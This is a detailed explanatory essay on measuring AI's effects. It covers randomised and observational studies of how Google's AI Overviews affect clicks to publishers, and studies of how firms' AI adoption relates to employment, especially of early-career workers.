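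In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had to revise its traffic figures because it had counted bots as people. Marshall Miller of the foundation explained in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (October 2025) that unusually heavy traffic in May and June had seemed to come from people, mostly in Brazil. After the foundation improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August, it found that much of the increase came from bots built to avoid detection. Human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. Miller attributed the decline to generative AI and social media, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much either contributed.

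A change in how views are counted can look like an effect of AI even when no reader has left. Suppose a site gets 100 million human views a month in each of two years, and in the first year it also counts 5 million bot views a month as human. If a better filter removes all the bots in the second year, the recorded figure falls from 105 million to 100 million, almost 5 per cent.

The 8 per cent fall could be overstated in the same way if the 2024 figures still include bots that the new rules would have caught. If these bots made up 3 per cent of the 2024 views, human views would have fallen from 97 to 92 for every 100 views counted in 2024, or by about 5 per cent. Without a better filter, bots can instead hide a loss of readers. If human views fall from 100 million to 92 million while undetected bot views rise from 5 million to 15 million, the total rises from 105 million to 107 million.

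A comparison group removes the error only if bots affect both groups equally. Suppose undetected bots make up 8 per cent of English views and 2 per cent of German views, and a new filter removes them in the month an AI feature launches. English views fall to 0.92 of their earlier level and German views to 0.98, a relative fall of 6 per cent, although human traffic hasn't changed. That is slightly more than the published effect of AI Overviews. Miller's revision concerned traffic in 2025, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's data end in December 2024, so the revision can't have produced their result.

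### When places get the feature at different times

The Wikipedia comparison is harder to extend into 2025 because Google began to launch AI Overviews in the European Union early that year, so German readers gradually become less useful as a comparison group. If researchers respond by including many countries, each counted as exposed from its own launch date, the standard regression with fixed effects for countries and months can give a badly wrong answer.

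In the invented example below, an AI feature is the only thing that changes traffic. It reduces a country's traffic by 5 in the first period after launch and by 15 in the second, as people get used to it. Country A gets the feature in period 2 and country B in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Country B | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Between periods 1 and 2, A loses 5 and B loses nothing, so the comparison correctly gives −5. Between periods 2 and 3, B gets the feature and loses 5. But A, which is now B's comparison group, loses 10 more because the feature's effect on A is still growing. The comparison gives −5 − (−10) = +5, as if AI had increased B's traffic. The standard regression averages the two results and gives zero, although AI reduced traffic for both A and B.

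Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard regression is a weighted average of such pairs, including pairs that use already affected places as the comparison. Using those places causes no error if the effect is immediate and then stays constant. AI's effects are unlikely to follow this pattern because the tools improve and people use them more over time.

The usual remedy, which Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published the same year, is to estimate the effect separately for each group of places with the same launch date and for each period after launch, then average the estimates. Each group is compared only with places that don't yet have the feature. If the example had a country C that never got the feature and stayed at 100, the method would give −5 and −15 for A and −5 for B, an average of −8.3, which is correct. Without C, it could estimate only A's effect in period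 2, because both countries have the feature by period 3.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan avoid the problem by using one launch date and ending each comparison before the feature reached the other edition's main market. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Italy's ban also avoids it, because everyone there lost access at once. Both approaches leave only a short period of data. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method allows a longer period, but only while some places still lack the feature, and AI Overviews had already reached more than 100 countries by early 2025.

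## Randomised experiments on search summaries and clicks

The Wikipedia comparison relied on readers in other countries, who have their own holidays, news and habits. A researcher who can choose who sees an AI feature doesn't need such stand-ins. If a computer picks people at random, those who see the feature and those who don't differ at the start only by chance. Both groups then live through the same interest rates, the same season and the same changes to Google's ranking rules. These influences move both averages by about the same amount and cancel in the subtraction:

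average with the feature − average without it = effect of the feature + chance difference

Chance differences between the groups shrink as the groups grow, and the standard error measures how large they are likely to be. Researchers don't need an exposure score, data from before the launch or an assumption of parallel trends. The comparison can still be biased if people drop out of one group more than the other, and the result may not hold for other people or other years.

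### Hiding AI Overviews with a browser extension

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran a randomised experiment on Google's results page. They had no access to Google's own systems, so they wrote a Chrome extension that altered the page on the user's computer after Google had sent it. The extension also recorded searches, clicks and time spent on other websites.

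They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 qualified. Each of them joined between 7 and 27 January 2026, for two weeks, and a random draw placed them in one of three groups:

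- 396 people saw Google as usual, including its AI Overviews;
- 374 people saw the same pages without AI Overviews, with the other results moved up to fill the gap;
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

Google still produced the Overviews that the extension hid, so the researchers knew which searches had triggered one in both of the first two groups. About 41 per cent of these searches had. At the end of the experiment, more than 95 per cent of people in these groups said they had noticed no change or were not sure.

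Radsch (2026), who discussed the paper at a webinar, reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the researchers checked that Google made no major change to its algorithm during the experiment. This suggests that the weeks they studied were fairly ordinary. The comparison between the groups would have been valid even with such a change, because it would have affected both.

### The effect on clicks

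The paper's June 2026 revision gives these results for searches that triggered an Overview. Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid links to other websites, including links inside the Overview.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of the Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% |
| Searches without an organic click | 73% | 54% | +34.5% |

The researchers calculated the percentages from unrounded figures, so recalculating them from the rounded figures gives slightly different results. People in both groups clicked on adverts about 0.02 times per search, but a rate that low makes small changes hard to detect.

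The other 59 per cent of searches serve as a placebo test, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. In the first version of the paper, the ordinary group averaged 0.63 organic clicks on these searches and the group with hidden Overviews averaged 0.66, a difference well within chance. The researchers also swapped the two groups after two weeks. Among the roughly 60 per cent of participants who had kept the extension, clicks fell for those who got Overviews back and rose for those who lost them.

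The first version, from April 2026, reported a 38 per cent fall in clicks, based on group averages of 0.38 and 0.61 clicks per search. The revision uses 68,089 searches instead of 70,132 from the same number of people, so the researchers seem to have cleaned the search records rather than collected more data. The gap between the groups grew from 0.23 or 0.24 clicks per search to 0.25, a small change compared with the margin of error, which is about 0.06 either way judging by the standard errors in the April version.

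Nearly all the loss in clicks came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 87 per cent of them. Overviews in that position cut clicks per search by 47 per cent, from 0.60 to 0.32. When the Overview appeared lower down, people made 0.68 clicks per search with it and 0.69 without it. The highest-ranked ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12.

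Google decides where an Overview goes and may put it lower for different kinds of searches, so moving every Overview down the page might not restore the clicks. Agarwal and Sen point out that only random variation in position could settle this.

Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that Overviews appeared on 53 per cent of informational searches, where people want to learn something, but on only 15 per cent of searches for a particular website and 6 per cent of searches connected with a purchase or similar task. The loss of clicks was large on informational searches. Clicks did not change measurably on the other two types, but those estimates are noisy because they rest on few Overviews.

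### Whether people search more

If summaries led people to search more, clicks per search could fall while clicks per person stayed level. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches. People with Overviews made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, and people without them made about 5 fewer. The margin of error on that difference runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. By chance, the group with Overviews had visited Google about 11 per cent more often in the 20 days before the experiment, which could explain the gap.

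An experiment at *The Washington Post* found that AI answers led readers to search more. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,561 readers who used the search box on the newspaper's website in October and November 2024. A random 10,922 of them saw an AI answer with links to articles above the usual results. These readers opened 18 per cent fewer articles per search but searched 29 per cent more, so they opened about 6 per cent more articles each (0.82 × 1.29 = 1.06).

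The result doesn't transfer easily to Google. Further searches on a newspaper's website can lead only to its own articles, but on Google they may lead to other publishers or end on Google's page.

The share of readers the newspaper assigned to AI answers also varied from day to day, and the period included the US presidential election. If the share was high on a busy news day, a simple comparison of the two groups would partly reflect differences between busy and quiet days. Comparing readers who arrived on the same day avoids this problem.

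### AI Mode and the satisfaction survey

Across all searches, with and without Overviews, people in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people who saw Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many participants removed the extension or installed another one that forced ordinary results. Those who stayed may differ from those who left. The measure also counts a whole conversation as one search, so clicks per question were even lower if people asked several separate questions in one conversation.

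After two weeks, the researchers asked participants to rate their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged about 4 both with and without Overviews, with differences close to zero. Ratings in the AI Mode group were lower by 1.14, 1.15 and 0.87 points, respectively. These participants had not chosen AI Mode, and people who choose it may like it better.

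The survey can't support Radsch's conclusion that Overviews give users nothing, because someone who saves ten seconds on a search may not remember it two weeks later. In Eric Seufert's interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal accepts that the survey may have missed small gains in convenience. The low ratings for AI Mode show that the survey could detect a large change, so any benefit from Overviews is probably modest.

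A second randomised experiment on Google, by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, appeared in August 2026. According to its title, as given by Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research*, it also found fewer referrals to publishers and no better experience for users. Frommholz (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, tested summaries in a social science search engine with 30 people, who clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

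### Observational studies of clicks

Most other estimates compare searches that had an AI summary with searches that did not. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

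Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. Pew found summaries on 8 per cent of searches with one or two words, but on 53 per cent of searches with ten words or more and 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word. Someone who asks when the next full moon is might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Comparing pages with and without summaries would wrongly attribute that person's behaviour to AI.

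Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to remove this difference from the Pew data with a regression that allowed for the length and wording of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. The coefficient for a summary was −0.68, which means the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) were about half as high when a summary appeared (e^−0.68 = 0.51).

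The model lets the gap in clicks vary with a search's wording, so that coefficient doesn't apply equally to all searches. The coefficients imply that a summary is associated with 47 per cent lower odds of a click for a two-word search that is not a question, but only 21 per cent lower odds for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb. Some of these estimates are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that the gap is smallest on the kind of search that most often gets a summary. Chapekis and colleagues say their data cannot support causal claims.

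Pew also didn't see the results pages that people saw in March. It reran their searches in April to find out which produced a summary, but the results can change within weeks, so some pages may be in the wrong group. Such errors usually make the gap between groups look smaller, so they may bias the result in the opposite direction to the selection problem.

The experiment makes it possible to measure how much selection matters, because it shows what people do on the same kind of search when the summary is missing. These are the figures for organic clicks per search from the April version:

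| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

An observational study would have only the data in the left-hand column, so it would compare 0.38 with 0.63 and report a 40 per cent fall in clicks. The top row shows the true effect, a 38 per cent fall from 0.61 to 0.38. Selection bias was small here because searches that triggered an Overview drew almost as many clicks as other searches when the Overview was removed.

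The bias is larger for the share of searches that end without a click. An observational study would compare 72 per cent with 50 per cent and report a 44 per cent rise, while the experiment compares 72 per cent with 54 per cent and finds a 33 per cent rise. Selection on clicks was modest in this sample but may not be in others.

### Ahrefs' figures of 34.5 and 58 per cent

Two widely quoted estimates come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Its own report, *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), compares 150,000 search phrases that had an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational phrases that had none. It measures the click-through rate of the first organic result on desktop computers, or clicks divided by *impressions* (the number of times the result appeared).

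| Phrases | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an Overview in 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | −78% |
| Without an Overview in 2025 | 7.6% | 3.9% | −49% |

Ahrefs assumed that, without Overviews, the first group's rate would have fallen in the same proportion as the second's, to about 3.7 per cent. The actual rate was 58 per cent below that. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, so it depends on parallel trends.

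The weak point is the second row, where the click rate halved on phrases without an Overview, so something other than a visible Overview caused that fall. Ahrefs suggests that other features that answer questions on Google's page have grown, such as boxes with a short extract from a website. If those features or chatbots took more clicks from phrases with Overviews than from phrases without them, which seems likely for simple factual questions, the 58 per cent includes their effect.

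In the experiment's closest comparison, clicks on the first organic result fell 48 per cent, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, when an Overview was at the top of the page. The experiment took place only weeks after Ahrefs' last month of data, so Ahrefs' figure is probably somewhat too high, but not far too high.

Ahrefs' first study, which covered March 2024 to March 2025, used the same method and arrived at 34.5 per cent. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the click rate on phrases with an Overview fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent, which on its own is a fall of 64 per cent. The rise from 34.5 to 58 per cent may mean that Overviews reduced clicks more as Google developed them, but the two studies also cover different lengths of time and different phrases.

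Another marketing company, Seer Interactive, reported that the organic click rate on searches with Overviews fell by 61 per cent between June 2024 and September 2025. According to PPC Land, the click rate on adverts fell by 68 per cent on the same searches. In the experiment, hiding Overviews didn't change clicks on adverts. The experiment has little power to detect small effects on adverts, but a fall of two-thirds would have shown up as a rate of 0.02 against 0.06, so much of the fall in advert clicks that Seer found probably had another cause. That cause may also have affected the organic click rate.

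### From clicks to a site's total traffic

A 40 per cent fall in clicks doesn't mean that a website loses 40 per cent of its visitors. Many searches have no Overview, and many visitors don't come from search at all. The step from one to the other is a multiplication:

fall in total visits = share of searches with an Overview × fall in clicks on those searches × share of visits that come from search

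Using the experiment's figures, the product of the first two terms is 0.41 × 0.398 = 0.163, so the average site loses about 16 per cent of its visits from Google. If 40 per cent of its visits come from Google, it loses 0.163 × 0.40, or about 6.5 per cent of all its visits.

The result varies greatly between sites. The examples below use the trigger rates for different types of search and invented shares of visits from search. They apply the same 39.8 per cent fall to every type, which is probably too high for the shop.

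| Invented site | Searches with an Overview | Visits from search | Fall in total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference site that answers questions | 53% | 70% | 14.8% |
| News site with mixed searches | 41% | 30% | 4.9% |
| Online shop | 6% | 40% | 1.0% |

Agarwal and Sen's counts per person provide a check on the 16 per cent estimate. In the April version, people who stayed for the full two weeks made 51.4 organic clicks with Overviews. Without Overviews, they made 7.6 more on the searches that had triggered an Overview. Overviews therefore removed about 13 per cent of all organic clicks (7.6 ÷ 59.0), with a margin of error from about 6 to 18 per cent.

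A site whose pages usually rank first will lose more than the formula suggests, because the top result lost the most clicks.

The formula gives the total effect of Overviews compared with having none. Traffic reports usually give the change from one year to the next, which includes only part of this effect if Overviews were already present in the first year. If the share of searches with an Overview rose from the 18 per cent that Pew found in March 2025 to 41 per cent in January 2026, visits from Google to the average site would have fallen from 92.8 to 83.7 per cent of their level without Overviews, a drop of about 10 per cent.

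Search Engine Journal cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat in which publishers' traffic from Google search fell by roughly a third worldwide. On these rough numbers, growth in Overviews would explain less than a third of that fall. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers that found a median year-on-year fall of 10 per cent over eight weeks in mid-2025. Neither figure has a comparison group, unlike Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia estimate, though that estimate dates from 2024.

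### Changes to Google's ranking and reporting

Google changes its search engine often, and some changes fell close to the arrival of AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. They disturb any before-and-after comparison of a site's traffic:

- March and April 2024: a "core update", a broad revision of how Google ranks pages, ran from 5 March to 19 April and ended less than four weeks before the launch.
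- May 2024: Google began to enforce its policy against "site reputation abuse", where a trusted website hosts outside material, such as coupon pages, that benefits from the site's good ranking. Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google's AI-generated search results* lists this crackdown among publishers' other worries about search.
- August, November and December 2024, and March, June and December 2025: further core updates.
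- September 2025: Google stopped supporting a setting that let one results page return 100 results instead of the usual ten.

A Google core update can move a site from first place to tenth within days. A news site that lost half its search traffic this way in April 2024 would show a sharp fall in any comparison of 2023 with 2025, even if no reader saw an AI Overview. Ahrefs' measure is less sensitive to such ranking changes because it follows whichever page ranks first.

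Companies that track search rankings for their clients used a Google setting to load 100 results at a time, and each load could count as an impression for every page on the list. When the setting stopped working in September 2025, many of these impressions disappeared from Google's reports to site owners. This could raise a page's reported click rate without any change in readers' behaviour. Suppose a page ranked fortieth had 100 clicks and 10,000 impressions, 4,000 of them from tracking programs. Removing those 4,000 impressions would raise its click rate from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

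Impressions can also rise without any change in clicks. WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like* gives Seer Interactive's figures for pages that Overviews cited. Between September and October 2025, impressions for these pages rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million, while clicks went from 398,798 to 400,271. The click rate halved, from 2.52 to 1.21 per cent, even though the sites lost no visitors. Click counts are therefore safer than click rates for comparing one month with another.

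Google changed its reports again in December 2026, when it began showing site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, points out that these reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced, because they count only the visitors who clicked.

### Google's claims about volume and quality

Google denies that Overviews have greatly reduced traffic to websites. In an August 2025 blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), its head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote that total organic clicks were "relatively stable year-over-year" and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks to websites than a year ago". She defined quality clicks as "those where users don't quickly click back". She also wrote that people were searching more, and that some of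 the reported declines had begun before Google launched its AI features.

Google's Liz Reid said on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2026 that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which a user picks up a quick fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). Google also called Pew's work "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and disputes the Wikipedia study's measure of referrals (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). Google has not published data that would let others check its figures.

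The experiment directly tests the claim that Overviews mainly remove bounce clicks, meaning short, unsatisfying visits. If that were true, hiding the Overviews with the extension should bring those visits back and make the average visit look worse. The revised paper reports no significant difference between the groups on any of three measures. In both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page, and about 18 per cent of visits ended within ten seconds without any further action. Time on the website was also similar.

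The published rates show how far the data are from the strongest form of Google's claim. With Overviews, 18 per cent of 0.37 clicks, or 0.07 per search, were short visits. If all of the 0.25 clicks that Overviews removed had been short visits too, their share without Overviews would have been:

(0.07 + 0.25) ÷ 0.62 = 0.52

The actual share stayed at about 18 per cent. Sen notes that the researchers couldn't see whether visitors bought anything, and that Google may define quality differently. Clicks on links inside the Overviews made up only 7 or 8 per cent of clicks on those searches, too few to judge their quality separately.

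The experiment is much weaker evidence about Google's total click volume, which depends on the number of searches as well as on clicks per search. If Overviews remove 16 per cent of clicks per search, a rise of about 20 per cent in searches would keep total clicks level (1 ÷ 0.837 = 1.195). Reid's statement about stable volume could therefore be true alongside the 39.8 per cent fall. Even then, publishers would have received more visits without the Overviews, unless the Overviews themselves caused the extra searches.

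### Phones, chatbots, publishers and time

The extension works only in Chrome on desktop computers, so the experiment can't test whether losses are larger on phones. Radsch expects they are, and the small screen makes this plausible. Chapekis and colleagues note that an Overview on a phone may show no sources until the user taps for more.

The participants, who took surveys for pay and averaged 38 years of age, were also not typical of all Google users. Hiding Overviews raised clicks by 0.32 per affected search among people above the median age of 37 and by 0.18 among younger people, so an older population might show a larger effect. The effect was also larger among people who felt comfortable with AI tools, so the sample would overstate it if Prolific users are more comfortable with these tools than most people.

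Participants had to have searched on Google recently, so the sample excludes people who had largely stopped using it. A reader who now asks ChatGPT instead makes no Google search, so clicks per search don't reflect that loss. The 16 per cent covers Overviews alone, and a site may lose more readers to chatbots.

Publishers can respond to Overviews in ways that an experiment on individual users can't measure. The UK's competition authority has given publishers the right to keep their content out of Overviews while staying in the ordinary results. But Google can still show an Overview based on other sites, so a publisher that opts out alone may not regain the lost clicks. The experiment removed the whole Overview, which is closer to what would happen if all publishers withdrew.

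A site that opts out can also lose the visitors that Overviews send it. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to estimate that number, and that may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings. The estimated share of 21 per cent is well above the 7 or 8 per cent in the experiment, but it comes from a single site without random assignment.

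The two-week experiment was too short to show how habits develop. Overviews had been standard in the United States for more than a year and a half when it began, so the people who lost them had already learned to expect an answer on Google's page. They may have clicked less than people who had never seen an Overview, in which case the experiment understates the total effect. Sen suggests that users may yet learn to scroll past Overviews, which would reduce the loss to publishers, or that Google may move its search towards AI Mode, which would increase it. If lower traffic leads publishers to produce less, everyone will also have less to click on, whether or not they see Overviews.

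## Firms that adopt AI and employers that blame it

Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned who saw an AI feature, but researchers can rarely choose which companies adopt AI. Most of the labour studies so far relied on exposure scores instead of records of who uses AI. Two other kinds of evidence come closer to measuring actual use. Some studies identify the workers and firms that adopted AI and follow their pay and staffing, and others count the jobs that employers say they cut because of AI.

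### Chatbot users in Danish records

In late 2023, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers, to take a survey about chatbots. They did the same in late 2024, and about 25,000 people gave complete answers each time. They matched the answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

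By the second survey, chatbot use depended heavily on the employer. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff to use it, 93 per cent of workers had tried one at work and 28 per cent used one every day. Where employers did none of this, 41 per cent had tried one and 7 per cent used one daily.

The survey did not record when people started using chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard used November 2022 as the starting date for everyone and separately analyzed those who were already users in the 2023 survey. They compared users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, controlling for occupation, age, gender and experience.

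Chatbot users earned about 9 per cent more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent more if not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT and did not change afterwards. The confidence intervals rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent. Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day showed no change either. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had the same trend in total hours as others, to within 2 per cent, and the share of early-career staff differed by no more than a third of a percentage point.

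Occupation was the one outcome that did change. Users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupations since ChatGPT's release, so the method can detect a change.

An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* ruled out effects above 1 per cent, a figure people still quote, but the current limit is 2 per cent. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), employed Americans spent only 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would have fallen by only about 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. A limit of 2 per cent barely excludes this extreme case, if it does at all.

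Meng and Chen re-estimated two US comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI and found that neither could rule out the possibility that all the time saved with AI had been turned into job cuts. In one comparison, job cuts on that scale would lower employment by about 0.36 per cent for every 1 per cent of working time spent with AI, which is within the estimate's upper limit of 0.39 per cent.

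The Danish workplace comparison is also diluted, because people use chatbots in both groups. About 18 per cent of workers used one daily where employers only encouraged it, against 7 per cent where employers did nothing, a difference of 11 points. If only daily use changed staffing, a 2 per cent effect on a workplace's hours would correspond to a much larger effect on the hours of daily users:

2 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 18 per cent

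The comparison of individual workers leaves out anyone who had lost a job in the 11 occupations by June 2024 and not found another in them, because the researchers drew their 2024 sample from people working in those occupations that month. The workplace comparison avoids this problem because it uses records of everyone a workplace employed, including people who left.

### Job adverts as a sign of adoption

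Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested whether AI reduces demand for junior staff more than for senior staff. Their data cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025 and come from Revelio Labs, which compiles online career profiles and job adverts.

To date adoption, they searched the adverts for keywords related to generative AI, then used a language model to pick out those for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build the technology into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter from its first such advert. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted one. These firms were 3.7 per cent of the total but had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

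From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends in firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. From the first quarter of 2023 it fell in adopting firms relative to the others, by about 9 per cent after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The researchers also found a fall of roughly 9 per cent when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes company-wide shocks. When they measured time from each firm's first advert, they found no significant difference in the eight quarters before it, and junior employment was 8 per cent lower eight quarters after it.

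Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the interest-rate explanation at the firm level. They measured how junior employment responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found no sign that firms that adopted AI reacted differently from others. This test is more direct than the payroll study's index of occupations because it covers the same firms whose junior jobs declined.

Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler argue that it makes juniors in particular less worth hiring, and comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm wouldn't remove such an effect. The long delay after offices closed is evidence against this explanation here too.

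A fall that starts in early 2023 is also hard to attribute to AI, an objection Iscenko and Curto Millet raised to the payroll study. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, though their data cannot test this directly. They add that the fall may prove temporary if firms overestimated the technology.

### AI spending and headcount

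Payment records date AI adoption more precisely. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) studied 21,559 US firms that pay their bills and card expenses through the company Ramp, and took staff numbers from Revelio's career profiles. All three researchers work for Ramp or Revelio. They date adoption to the start of a firm's first three consecutive months of spending at least $100 a month on AI, which excludes a brief trial by one employee.

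They then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month and the rest less than $3. They compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, using those firms only until they adopted.

Over the 24 months after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders rose by 10.2 per cent and entry-level headcount by 12.0 per cent. Light spenders showed no significant change in either.

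| Study | What counts as adoption | Comparison | Change in early-career jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces that don't encourage them | None (share of staff, to within 0.33 points) |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | First advert for a GenAI integrator | Firms with no such advert | −9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Three months in a row with AI spending of $100 or more | Later adopters | +12% for heavy spenders, no clear change for light spenders |

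The two US studies both take their workforce data from Revelio, but they cover very different firms and reach opposite results for junior staff. Ramp's heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, while the firms that advertised for integrators were more than four times the size of the average firm in their sample (16 ÷ 3.7 = 4.3). Ramp's light spenders averaged 193 employees, and their entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point.

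The growth at heavy spenders is unlikely to be mainly an effect of AI. Before adoption, their median headcount growth was already 8.9 per cent a year, against 1.6 per cent at firms that never adopted. Using later adopters as the comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 3 of the 11 months before adoption the researchers tested, heavy spenders already differed significantly from this group.

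The size of the estimate is also suspicious. It reaches 57 per cent by the 24th month, though with a wide margin of error. For a firm with 27 employees that spends $34 a month on AI for each, this would mean that about $900 a month led to 15 extra staff. More likely, a young company raises money, then hires people and buys AI tools at the same time. About a third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted.

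*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), an earlier paper based on Ramp's payment records, looked at freelance work instead of employees. Firms that spent heavily on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release later cut that spending and took up AI more intensively. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents more spending on AI. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the marketplaces' share of Ramp customers' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

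This result is in the same direction as those of the platform studies of writing and translation. But AI may not have done a dollar's worth of work for three cents, because the firms may have dropped some projects altogether. Firms chosen for unusually high initial spending also tend to spend less later, with or without AI.

### Problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't a promising direction, but they cite four problems from a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may change their behavior before they adopt, and adoption can affect firms that don't adopt.

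Selection can make AI's effect on jobs look better or worse than it is. Well-run firms may adopt AI early but would have grown anyway, while struggling firms may adopt it to save money but would have shrunk anyway. In Denmark, a firm's age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3 per cent of the differences in encouragement to use AI within an occupation, so many similar firms made different choices. This eases the concern about selection, although the registers don't record how good the managers are.

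In a Census Bureau survey, 18 per cent of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues. In a 2026 survey of executives in four countries, the share was 69 per cent. Kharazian and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to how the questions are worded and whether large firms are given more weight.

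Counting only firms that advertise for AI specialists as adopters misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT on their own accounts. Suppose that AI cuts junior jobs by 10 per cent wherever people use it, and that half of the supposed non-adopters use it. Junior jobs at the supposed non-adopters then fall by 5 per cent on average, so comparing the two groups shows a fall of just over 5 per cent instead of 10 (0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947).

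A firm that doesn't adopt AI can also lose business to one that does. Suppose two competing agencies have 100 staff each. One adopts AI, lowers its prices and wins enough clients from the other to grow to 110 staff, while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter has gained 25 jobs relative to its rival, but the two firms together have lost 5. Some of the growth at Ramp's heavy spenders could have come from competitors too. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found no adverse effect on employment at European firms that adopted AI, but jobs at their competitors could still have fallen.

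### Young workers' losses without a gap between adopters and others

Early-career employment fell in Denmark too. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, the early-career share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8 per cent. The fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43 per cent of workplaces did so, and their confidence interval allows for an extra fall of at most 0.33 points at each. Adoption can therefore account for at most:

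0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

That is less than a quarter of the decline.

A comparison of firms that adopted AI with firms that did not can show no effect even if employment of young exposed workers really fell, as long as the cause affected both groups equally. Higher interest rates or a weak economy could be such a cause. So could AI itself, if employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected the technology to replace them, whether or not they had adopted it. The early-career share of workers would then fall equally in both groups, and the difference between them would be zero even though AI was the cause. Unrecorded AI use at firms counted as non-adopters would also shrink the difference.

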